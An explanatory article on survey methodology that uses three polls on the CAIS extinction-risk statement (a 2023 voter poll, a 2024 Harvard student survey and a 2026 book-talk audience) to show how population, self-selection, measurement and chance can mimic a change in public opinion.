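# How to tell real changes in opinion about AI risk from differences between surveys

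## Three polls that asked about the same sentence

Surveys of opinion on AI risk measure how people see the harm that artificial intelligence might do, including human extinction. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, includes 45 US surveys that the group considered high-quality. Journalists, campaigners and researchers use such surveys to judge whether the public is growing more worried, often by comparing an older result with a newer one and treating the difference as a change of opinion.

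A difference between two survey results sometimes reflects a real change in opinion, but surveys rarely differ only in date. Pollsters question different people, recruit them in different ways, and may offer them different answer choices. Any of these differences can shift a percentage as much as a real change in opinion would.

Three polls asked people whether they agreed with the same sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed, and in April 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. At a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026, 93% of 89 people in the audience agreed before the talk and 96% agreed afterwards. The public may have come to take the risk more seriously, or the results may differ because each poll asked a different group of people.

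### Where the sentence comes from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the sentence on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter.

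According to the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted the statement to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

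The CAIS statement was therefore written for experts to sign, and a text that many people can sign has to leave a lot out. It contains no probability, date, policy or cost. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still agree with it because they think even a small chance of so large a loss deserves attention. Agreement expresses a prioritisation view, which is an opinion about how much attention a risk deserves, not how likely it is.

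Before the talk, 57% of the Harvard audience thought that if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is 40% or higher. Since 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, at least 36% must have agreed with it while putting the chance below 40%.

The priority people give an issue can also change while their opinion about it stays the same. Keeter gives the example of abortion in the United States in *Polling course overview*, an introduction to polling from the Pew Research Center. After the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, Pew found no dramatic shift in whether Americans thought abortion should be legal. Yet the share of registered voters who called it very important to their midterm vote rose from 43% in March 2022 to 56% in August. Agreement that AI risk should be a priority could likewise rise even if nobody's estimate of the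 danger has changed.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked US adults about the CAIS statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its release.

### The three results

YouGov, an online polling company, surveyed 1,001 US voters between 18 and 21 July 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank. The institute reported the 70% agreement in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. AI Impacts adds that 11% disagreed, which leaves 19% who took neither side, and describes the institute as a pro-caution advocacy organisation. That leaning matters less than usual here because CAIS had already fixed the sentence's wording, though the institute still commissioned the questions around it.

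The Harvard Undergraduate Association commissioned the student survey, which ran from 18 to 24 April 2024. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, received 326 responses and kept 273 after a check for careful reading. Their abstract describes students who agreed with the sentence as believing that the risk deserves "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war. That is stronger than the sentence the students saw, which placed the risk "alongside" those two without calling it equally urgent.

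*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the event survey. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, led the conversation that followed. Harvard's notice for the event named Soares as a signatory of a 2023 open letter on extinction risk, evidently the CAIS statement. Some of the audience may well have recognized the statement when the survey asked about it, and known that Soares had signed it.

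| Survey | Population | Date | Sample size | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter poll | US voters | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Student survey | Harvard undergraduates | 18–24 April 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Event survey | People attending a Harvard book talk | 11 March 2026 | 89 | 93% before the talk, 96% after |

Kestin and Soares compare the 96% with the two earlier polls. The 93% is the fairer figure to compare, because YouGov's voters and the students had not spent an hour discussing the case for extinction risk before they answered.

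### What Kestin and Soares infer

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the gap between their audience and the national poll may partly reflect different populations, but say the result is also "consistent with" the hypothesis that support for prioritising the risk has risen as AI has advanced. They warn that differences in population, timing and context limit any direct comparison, and that people who chose to attend a talk with such a provocative title probably do not represent anyone else. They also think it plausible that perceptions of the risk shifted in every population between 2023 and 2026, as AI systems became far more capable.

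All of this is reasonable, but a result is consistent with a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis does not rule it out. It is evidence for the hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Kestin and Soares report likelihood ratios for the shifts within the room, such as 223 to 1 for the rise in agreement over the evening, but none for the comparison with the earlier polls. They probably could not have calculated one, because they had no survey of a similar audience from 2023. If such an audience would also have agreed at around 93% that year, which seems likely enough, the ratio is close to 1 and the figure is almost no evidence of a trend.

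The same paper discusses another gap more fully. Before the talk, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment in the 40–60% band. AI researchers who answered a similar question in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares do not conclude that belief in the danger has grown tenfold. They point to the self-selected audience, the different populations, an added instruction to assume that companies proceed largely unimpeded, the use of answer bands where the researchers had typed in a number, and more than two years of AI progress. Most of these differences also apply to the 70% and the 93%.

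### A collapse followed by a surge

In date order, agreement in the three polls was 70%, 40% and 93%. If these differences were entirely due to changes in opinion, agreement would have fallen by 30 points in nine months and then risen by 53 points in the next 23 months.

The natural explanation for the drop is that Harvard undergraduates are not representative of the American electorate. Kestin and Soares do not suggest that opinion itself swung, though such a swing is possible. Keeter writes that public opinion on most issues is remarkably stable, but that outside events can move it, especially when people are first learning about a new topic. AI risk was new to most people in 2023.

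If differences between the surveys can lower agreement by 30 points between July 2023 and April 2024, they can also raise it by 23 points between the voter poll and the event survey. A reader who attributes the fall to the difference between students and voters, but takes the smaller rise as a real change in opinion, is judging the two results by different standards.

The size of the rise also depends on the starting point. It is 23 points measured from the voters and 53 measured from the students. Only 4 of the 89 attendees were undergraduates, about half worked outside academia, and another 15% had retired, so the students aren't necessarily the closer match just because both surveys happened at Harvard.

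Other polls from 2023 put American agreement with the CAIS statement below 70%. AI Impacts lists a Rethink Priorities poll from early June in which 59% of US adults agreed. In a YouGov poll of 2,000 people dated 5 June, 55% agreed strongly or somewhat. Six weeks later, YouGov found 70% agreement among voters. If the June polls were the baseline, the "rise" to 93% would be 34 or 38 points, even though nothing about the Harvard audience would have changed.

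### Some terms from survey research

A survey's population is the group its result is supposed to describe, and its sample is the people who answer. The voter poll's population is US voters, and the student survey's is Harvard undergraduates. The event survey's population is less clear. Its 93% is exact for the 89 people who answered and less certain for the full audience of about 180, and it is not obvious what larger group that audience could represent.

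In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. Pollsters can get close to this by writing to addresses drawn at random from the US Postal Service's list of homes. The known chance applies only to the invitation, and most people contacted for a typical poll decline. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers from which an online pollster draws respondents. Volunteers may join through advertisements, for example, or websites that pay small rewards for answering surveys.

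The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checks three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks on matters such as voting, health and work, most of them from government surveys or records. The probability-based panels missed the benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Some errors were much larger. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points, for example. These benchmarks concern facts about people's lives, but no official record exists of how many Americans think AI risk should be a priority, so the opt-in error on that question could be larger or smaller than 5.8 points.

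Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. College graduates are more likely to answer polls than other people, so pollsters count each graduate a little less and everyone else a little more. This works for education because the census records it, but no census records how many people already worry about AI.

That gap in the records is why self-selection causes so much trouble. Self-selection occurs when people decide whether to attend or answer for reasons connected with their opinion. Rain that keeps half the audience at home hardly affects the result, but if people stay at home because they find talk of extinction silly, their view will be underrepresented, and weighting by age or education will not correct for that.

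A house effect is a lasting difference between pollsters' results that comes from their methods ("house" is the trade's word for a polling organisation). For *In Search of House Effects* (1978), Tom W. Smith looked for cases in which different houses had asked an identical question at about the same time, because when the house and the date both change, separating their effects becomes "difficult, if not downright impossible". The three Harvard and voter results have this problem because a different organisation collected each one at a different time.

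The effect can be large even among professionals trying to measure the same thing. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, a study of the 2004 Australian election, attributes a good portion of the differences between polls to the pollsters' methods rather than to changes in voters' opinions.

Two designs are better suited to measuring change. In a repeated cross-section, researchers put the same question to a fresh sample of the same population at each date, while in a panel study they question the same people more than once. (An opt-in panel, despite the name, is only a pool of volunteers, and a pollster may never ask any of them the same question twice.) A repeated cross-section measures only net change. If a tenth of the population starts to agree with a statement while another tenth stops, the percentage stays the same, and only a panel study would show that people had changed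 their minds in both directions.

The event survey is a very short panel study, since the same 89 people answered at the start and end of one evening. Comparing its result with those of the voter poll and the student survey is neither a panel study, because different people answered, nor a repeated cross-section, because they came from different populations.

### An accounting of the gap

Everything that can separate two survey results fits into one sum:

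**observed gap = real change + difference in population + self-selection + difference in measurement + chance**

Splitting the 23-point gap between the voter poll and the event survey into stages shows what each term means.

1. YouGov repeats its July 2023 poll in March 2026 without altering anything. Any movement in the views of US voters is real change.
2. YouGov then polls, by the same method, the people whom Harvard's publicity for the talk could reach. The further movement is the difference in population.
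3. It narrows the poll to those who would come to the talk and fill in a survey there. This adds self-selection.
4. The same people now answer in the lecture hall, on the event's own form. Wording, answer options and setting all belong to this difference in measurement.
5. Chance makes up the remainder, because another 1,001 voters, or another 89 members of such an audience, would have given slightly different percentages.

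The five terms add up to 23 points by construction, but only the total has been observed. If agreement among US voters rose by 15 points between 2023 and 2026, the other four terms add up to 8. If agreement didn't change, they add up to 23, and if it fell by 10, they add up to 33. The published percentages fit all three possibilities equally well. Terms can also cancel, so identical results from two surveys don't prove that opinion stayed the same.

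Changing the population first and the date second would divide the total slightly differently, because the real change in opinion among US voters may differ from the change among people who go to book talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Anyone who claims that opinion has risen therefore has to specify whose opinion.

Survey researchers have long divided up differences between polls in similar ways. *The Importance of House Effects for Repeated Public Opinion Surveys* lists four sources of difference: timing, how researchers turn a topic into questions, the target population and the polling organisation. The sum above has no separate term for the polling organisation's influence (house effects) because it works through recruitment and measurement. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, a brief from the US Administration for Children and Families, likewise traces error in opt-in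 panels to two main sources, representation and measurement.

Pollsters can't observe the five terms separately, but a good design can keep some of them small. When one organisation asks the same question in the same way of new samples from the same population, the differences in population, self-selection and measurement should be close to zero, so the gap between results should consist mostly of real change and chance.

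## What chance can and cannot explain

Chance is the only one of the five terms that a reader can estimate from the published results alone. To do so, the reader needs a percentage, a sample size and an assumption about how the pollster found the respondents.

### The standard error

Suppose exactly 70% of US voters agree with the CAIS statement and a pollster picks 1,001 of them at random. The poll might come out at 69% or 72%, depending on which voters the draw happened to include. If the pollster drew many such samples, the results would scatter around 70%. The standard error measures how widely:

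**standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)**

Here p is the proportion who agree and n is the sample size. For the voter poll, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,001) is 0.0145, or about 1.4 percentage points. Because n is under a square root, a pollster has to survey four times as many people to halve the error.

About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. Pollsters publish that distance as the margin of error, usually calculated for a result of 50%, where it is widest. It accounts only for chance in who ended up in the sample.

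| Survey | Agreed | Sample size | Standard error (points) | 1.96 standard errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter poll | 70% | 1,001 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Student survey | 40% | 273 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Event survey, before the talk | 93% | 89 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The event survey has a smaller standard error than the student survey, although it had a third as many respondents, because samples vary less when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

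### The gap in standard errors

For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the event survey and the voter poll, that is √(2.7² + 1.4²), or about 3.0 points. If the two populations agreed equally often, a gap of two or more standard errors would occur only about one time in twenty. The 23-point gap is more than seven standard errors wide, so chance did not produce it.

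That result doesn't identify the cause, because a significance test only checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from populations with the same level of agreement. The drop from 70% of voters to 40% of students is about nine standard errors, so the statistical case for a "fall" in agreement is even stronger than the case for a rise. YouGov's two 2023 results, 55% in early June and 70% in July, are about eight standard errors apart, but six weeks is a short time for 15% of the country to change its mind.

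The formula for a difference also requires two separate groups of people, so it does not apply to the evening at Harvard, where agreement among the same 89 people rose from 93% (83 people) to 96% (85 people). Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 223 to 1 for this rise, but that ratio covers movement anywhere on a five-point scale. Most of the movement was among people who already agreed, and the number who strongly agreed rose from 65 to 76.

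### Random sampling and results near 100%

All these calculations assume that the pollster drew respondents at random. The event survey didn't select people randomly, so its standard error of 2.7 points describes only how much the result would vary if its 89 respondents were a random sample from some larger group of similar people.

The voter poll does not strictly meet the assumption either, since YouGov recruits from an online panel of volunteers. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* notes that some opt-in polls carry no margin of error. YouGov's margin is meaningful if, after weighting, its volunteers resemble a random sample of voters, but the margin doesn't measure whether they do.

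The simple formula has another weakness when a result is close to 0% or 100%. For the event survey, it gives a 95% interval of 88% to 98.5%, but if 87 of the 89 people had agreed after the talk, the upper end would have passed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every percentage that, if true, would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, and it recalculates the standard error for each percentage. For 83 out of 89, it runs from 86% to 97%. It extends further below the observed result than above it, because results vary more from sample to sample when the true figure is 86% than when it is 97%.

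Tests of a difference often assume that both groups agree equally often, which here means pooling the samples at 72%. This raises the standard error of the difference to 5.0 points and reduces the gap from over seven standard errors to 4.7. That still rules out chance, but a sample of 89 people is too small to measure the improbability as precisely as "over seven" implies.

### The cost of weighting

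Weighting makes a sample more representative but the result less stable. Suppose graduates make up 600 of 1,000 respondents but only 40% of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half. The 400 non-graduates now account for 60% of the result, so a few unusual answers among them shift it more than they would without weighting.

The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which the squared standard error grows compared with a simple random sample of the same size. When weighting is the only complication, a common approximation is the sample size times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. In the example it is 1.17, so the 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 860.

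The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) gave the voter poll's margin of error as 3.3 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,001. The square of the ratio of these margins, the design effect, is about 1.14, so the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 880. Adjusting for this barely changes the comparison with the event survey, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of attendees.

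*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) examined 96 polls of the 2012 Senate races. Only 19 had margins of error larger than the simple random-sampling figure, and YouGov, which was more careful about this than most pollsters, conducted 14 of them. For a set of ABC, CBS and Gallup surveys from the same year, the standard errors should have been about 30% larger to account for weighting, which implies a design effect of about 1.7. Two polls with the same published margin of error may therefore differ in precision.

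### What elections reveal about total error

Unlike polls about AI risk, election polls can be checked against an official result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, to limit the effect of voters changing their minds.

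Election polls typically missed a candidate's share of the two-party vote by 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins implied. (This is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss.) Senate polls missed by 3.7 points and polls for governor by 3.9, while random sampling alone would have produced misses of 2.0 and 2.1. The gap was smaller for presidential polls, which missed by 2.5 points against an expected 2.0. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of governor polls and 88% of presidential polls.

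Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* turns this into the rule of thumb that the real margin is often about double the reported one. But the statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the 2018 paper's four authors, agreed with a commenter on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about total error, that doubling is not a general principle. Quadrupling a sample halves its stated margin but does not reduce bias from reaching the wrong people.

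Much of the polling error in the 2018 study was bias shared by polls of the same race, which tended to miss in the same direction. This shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. Averaging many polls reduces chance error but not shared bias.

Later elections give broadly similar figures once they are put on the same scale. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, covers 611 late polls. It reports an average miss of 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. These figures measure the error in the gap between two candidates, which moves by two points whenever one candidate's share moves by one. They are also plain averages, which are lower than root mean squares. If the errors follow a bell curve, the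 figures comparable to the earlier 3.5 are about 2.1 for 2024 and 3.3 for both 2020 and 2016.

Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points in the November 2026 midterms, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). They did so in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the direction of each miss were an independent coin toss, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 230 elections. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) also found that polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters' final surveys in six toss-up Senate races. YouGov missed the margin by an average of 3.98 points in the five races included in its average, or about 2 points on one candidate's share. That is in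 the usual range, though five races are too few to rate a pollster.

It is unclear how far these errors carry over to polls about AI. Morris blames most of the 2026 miss on pollsters' models of who would vote, a problem that a survey of all adults does not have. But election pollsters can adjust their samples using how people voted last time, and they have no comparable record of past opinion about extinction risk. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, cites a Pew finding that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party or past vote. An error of 3 or 4 points on the voter poll's 70% would be unsurprising, but it would leave most of the 23-point gap unexplained.

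### Why a larger sample does not cure bias

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a 60,000-person survey conducted around the 2024 election. Before weighting, the survey's 4,222 respondents in Texas estimated Donald Trump's vote share about as accurately as a random sample of 19 people would have, and its 88 respondents in Wyoming did about as well as a random sample of 17. Texas had nearly fifty times as many interviews, but they added almost no accuracy because Trump voters in both states were less likely to take part. Weighting after the election removed most of the error, but it relied on the actual result, and AI-risk pollsters never have a known result to use.

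In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculate how large nonresponse bias could be. Their example is a *New York Times*/Siena College poll of 1,532 voters with a stated margin of error of 2.8 points. Callers tried more than 113,000 people to get these responses, a response rate of about 1.4%. Without any assumptions about the other 98.6%, the total margin of error is about 49 points, wide enough to fit nearly any election result. Actual polls miss by far less, so the people who answer are evidently quite similar to those who don't. That inference rests on decades of election results, not on the sampling formula.

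Bias matters less for measuring change because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, a constant bias cancels out. If a pollster's method always overstates agreement by 4 points, a rise from 60% to 65% will appear as a rise from 64% to 69%, which is still 5 points.

The bias does not always stay constant, though. National presidential polls in 2024 overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.5 points, while polls of the 2026 House vote understated it by about 5. Measuring the swing between the elections from these polls would have missed 7 or 8 points of the change in the margin, which is equivalent to nearly 4 points of the party's share. This is a harsh test, because different people vote in midterms, but an error of 4 points would hide most of a real 5-point change in opinion about AI.

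### How many people it takes to detect a change

Suppose agreement among US adults really rises from 60% to 65%. A pollster who surveys a fresh random sample before and after wants a good chance of noticing. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. That means the pollster would detect the rise in four out of five such pairs of surveys, and would report a change in only one pair out of twenty if opinion had stayed the same. The number of people needed in each survey is:

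**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ at 0.60 and p₂ at 0.65, each wave needs about 1,470 people. Detecting a rise to 70% would take only about 350 people per wave, while detecting a rise to 62% would take more than 9,300.

Weighting increases these sample sizes in proportion to the design effect. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for a July 2026 survey gives a margin of 1.9 points for 3,554 respondents, which implies a design effect of about 1.3. Detecting the 5-point rise with a survey like that would take roughly 1,900 people per wave. Changes within a subgroup are even harder to detect. In an example from Pew Research Center, a typical national sample would include about 160 Hispanic adults, and the margin for that group would be 8 points. The margin on a change in that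 group between two such surveys would be about 11 points.

A small event survey can detect only large changes. If 80% of a similar Harvard audience had agreed in 2023, researchers would have needed about 105 people at each talk to reliably detect a rise to 93%, more than the 89 that Kestin and Soares had.

Repeating the voter poll is difficult for a different reason: nobody can now add respondents to the July 2023 sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, a new poll would need the equivalent of about 2,350 randomly chosen voters, more than twice the original number. No new poll could have that chance of detecting a rise smaller than about 4.3 points, even if it interviewed every voter in the country, because the 2023 result is too uncertain.

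## Who was asked and who chose to answer

Chance can't account for the 23-point gap between the voter poll and the event survey, so the next step is to examine who answered. For each of the three samples, a large group of people could have taken part, but only a few did.

### From population to answers

The talk was part of a series of science book talks that Harvard's Division of Science and its library organise with Harvard Book Store. About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in the form before the talk and 113 filled in the one after it. Kestin and Soares matched 89 people across the two forms. Anyone who arrived late, left early or skipped a form is missing from the results.

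The 89 respondents knew the subject unusually well. Only one had heard nothing about existential risk from AI, and 47% reported a great deal of exposure to the topic or called themselves experts. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) records that 33% of US adults had heard or read "a lot" about AI in August 2023. AI has become more familiar since then, but the Harvard question was narrower, covering one argument about AI rather than AI of any kind.

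Hirabayashi and colleagues advertised the student survey much more widely, to every Harvard undergraduate, through a student association email and the mailing lists of the student houses. They gave $10 gift cards to 100 randomly chosen respondents. Harvard College has about 7,000 undergraduates, so the 326 replies came from fewer than 5% of them. To check that students were reading the questions, the survey included an item about alien abduction that told them to choose the second option, and the researchers dropped the 53 who chose something else.

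The remaining 273 resembled the college's student body in gender and class year but not in field of study. There were too many computer science students and too few social science students, a mismatch that would occur by chance in about 2 of every 100 trillion samples. Hirabayashi and colleagues expected this, since students interested in technology are more likely to open a survey about AI, but they doubt that it affected the results much.

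The survey probably overstates Harvard students' concern slightly. Of the 273 respondents, 98 had taken a class on AI or machine learning, and they were more likely to agree with the CAIS statement (p = 0.005). If, for example, 55% of them and 32% of the rest agreed, overall agreement would be 40%. If only a fifth of all undergraduates had taken such a class, agreement across the college would be about 37%. Correcting for this would widen the gap between the students and the voters.

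The survey also did not attract mainly students who worry about extinction, although two of its four authors belonged to Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. When it invited students to write down their biggest concerns about generative AI, 44 of the 134 answers were about job loss and 9 were about extinction.

AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* describes its 1,001 voters only as online respondents who took the survey in English. They came from YouGov's opt-in panel. According to YouGov's *Panel methodology*, any adult living in the United States can sign up and earn points for answering surveys.

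YouGov usually tries to make such volunteers representative by matching. According to Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, YouGov first draws a random "target sample" from the population, then looks in its panel for a volunteer who resembles each person in it. For another AI poll in July 2023, YouGov drew the target sample from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs. EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023) reports that YouGov also weighted respondents in the voter poll by gender, age, race, education and region.

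Like weighting, matching works only on traits YouGov knows about, so a 50-year-old nurse who joined the panel may still worry more or less about AI than one who didn't. But people join the panel to answer questions on many topics, and only members YouGov invites can open a given survey, so a campaign group would struggle to fill a poll with its supporters.

| Survey | Who could take part | What they responded to | Answers analysed |
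|---|---|---|---|
| Voter poll | Voters on YouGov's panel | An invitation to a panel they had already joined | 1,001 |
| Student survey | About 7,000 Harvard undergraduates | An email about a survey on generative AI | 273 |
| Event survey | Anyone whom the publicity reached | A talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 89 |

Someone who joined YouGov's panel to collect points took part for reasons only weakly connected to their opinions about AI. The connection is stronger for a student who opened a survey about AI, and very strong for someone who spent an evening out to hear the argument that AI will kill everyone.

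### The attendees without a matched answer

Half the audience is missing from the event survey's results, and their views might have been different. Dominitz and Manski give a formula for the range of possible results when nothing is known about the people who didn't answer. If r is the share who answered and m is the share of those who agreed, then agreement in the whole group lies between:

**m × r** and **m × r + (1 − r)**

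The lowest possible figure for agreement counts none of the missing people as agreeing, and the highest counts all of them. At the talk, 83 of the 89 respondents agreed beforehand. If none of the other 91 attendees agreed, the figure is 83 of 180, or 46%. If they all agreed, it is 174 of 180, or 97%. The usual margin of error does not account for this 51-point range.

When a single figure is needed, Dominitz and Manski recommend the middle of the range because it limits the worst possible error. Here the middle is 71%, which is almost exactly the voter poll's result, but only by coincidence. The rule uses no information about the missing attendees, even though they came to the same talk as everyone else.

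The whole audience could have agreed no more often than the 2023 voters only if at most 43 of the 91 missing attendees (47%) agreed. They would then have been about half as likely to agree as the other 89 attendees. Some difference is easy to believe, since a sceptic who disliked the talk might well have left before the second form, but one that large is hard to believe. The range also narrows if the 40 people who filled in only the first form agreed as often as the 89 did. In that case, about 120 of 129 agreed beforehand, and the lowest possible figure for the audience rises from 46% to 67%.

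In the student survey, about 109 people agreed. Without assumptions about those who didn't respond, the same formula gives a range of 2% to 98% for agreement among the 7,000 undergraduates. The result is still useful, but only because most of the students who ignored the email probably did so for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### How strong self-selection would have to be

The people in the hall clearly agreed with the CAIS statement more often than US voters had in 2023. That may be only because supporters of the statement were more likely to come. How much more likely would they have to be to explain the difference?

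The calculation is easiest in odds, the number of people who agree for each person who doesn't. At 70% agreement, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.3. At 93%, they are 13.3. Bayes' rule connects the two:

**odds among respondents = k × odds in the population**

Here k is a supporter's probability of taking part divided by a non-supporter's. Getting from 2.3 to 13.3 requires a k of about 5.7.

Suppose the publicity reached 10,000 people, of whom 7,000 agreed with the statement. The 83 supporters in the survey would be about 1.2% of the 7,000, and the other 6 respondents would be 0.2% of the remaining 3,000. Supporters would therefore have been almost six times as likely to turn up and complete both forms.

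| Agreement in the population | Where the figure comes from | k needed to reach 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Student survey, April 2024 | 20 |
| 55% | YouGov, early June 2023 | 11 |
| 59% | Rethink Priorities, early June 2023 | 9 |
| 70% | Voter poll, July 2023 | 5.7 |
| 80% | A supposed rise of ten points since the voter poll | 3.3 |

The first four rows assume that opinion has not changed. The last assumes a real rise, which reduces the self-selection needed. Every row produces the same 93%, so the event survey can't show which is true. With only 89 respondents, k is also imprecise. The Wilson interval of 86% to 97% allows k to be anywhere from about 2.6 to 13 when the population figure is 70%.

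A k of 20 would be hard to believe, but it is needed only if we assume that the audience was drawn from people like Harvard undergraduates, and only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates.

A k of 5.7 is plausible, mostly because 19% of people in the voter poll took neither side. People without an opinion on a subject seldom attend an evening event about it. If none of them had come, and supporters and opponents had been equally likely to attend and answer, agreement in the hall would have been 70 out of 81, or 86%, which accounts for 16 points of the 23-point gap. To reach 93%, supporters would then need to be only about twice as likely as opponents to attend and answer.

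The title of the talk surely made people more likely to come and hear Soares speak if they already considered extinction from AI a serious danger, and 57% of the respondents arrived believing that the chance of catastrophe was 40% or more. But k may have been modest. Regulars at a book series may come whatever the subject is, and some people enjoy hearing a claim they think is absurd. Publicity around Harvard also reached people who may already have agreed more often than the average voter. If 80% of them agreed in 2023, a k of 3.3 would have been enough.

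### Self-selection in other surveys

Vaccination surveys give some idea of how large k can get, because governments counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official figures for US adults who had received a first COVID-19 dose. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, working with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 per wave, and a survey by the news site Axios and the pollster Ipsos had about 1,000.

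By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high. The smallest survey's estimate was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

An overestimate of 17 points requires a k of at least 2, whatever the true rate. Vaccinated people were therefore at least twice as likely as others to end up in the Facebook results, even after weighting, although nobody had advertised the survey as an event for people who believed in vaccines. (Some of the error may have come from false answers, which would lower the figure.)

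*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that a sister survey in India did much worse, with an average overestimate of 37 points, which requires a k of at least 4.7. Most of this error probably came from who used Facebook rather than from who chose to answer. About 76% of Facebook's adult users in India had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults, so the survey would have missed most of the country even if every user had replied.

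YouGov's panel has shown a smaller effect. Chooi analysed a 60,000-person election survey that drew its respondents from that panel by matching. Before weighting, Donald Trump's share among respondents confirmed to have voted was typically about 12 points below his actual share of the state's vote. If his actual share was 50%, a gap of that size means other voters were about 1.6 times as likely as his supporters to be in the sample.

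k was around 2 in surveys whose topic gave people little reason to take part or stay away, and nearly 5 where the survey could reach only an unusual part of the population. It might be higher still for a talk whose title states a thesis, so a k near 6 is a reasonable guess for the Harvard event even if opinion did not change from 2023 to 2026.

### The data defect correlation

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed a survey's error in an equation that holds exactly for any sample, random or not:

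**error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. The term f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ measures how much opinions vary across the population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is largest when opinion is evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and holding the opinion. If supporters are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the survey overestimates support.

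In a random sample, ρ is almost zero, typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population size. Without random selection, ρ can be larger, and the middle term multiplies it. Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large 2016 election survey, which would ordinarily count as no correlation. But with that ρ, a survey of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would have been only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

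The event survey had 89 respondents, so if the population is roughly 160 million US voters, the middle term is about 1,340. If 70% of those voters agreed, a ρ of just 0.0004 is enough to produce the whole 23-point gap. In a random sample, ρ would typically be about 0.00008.

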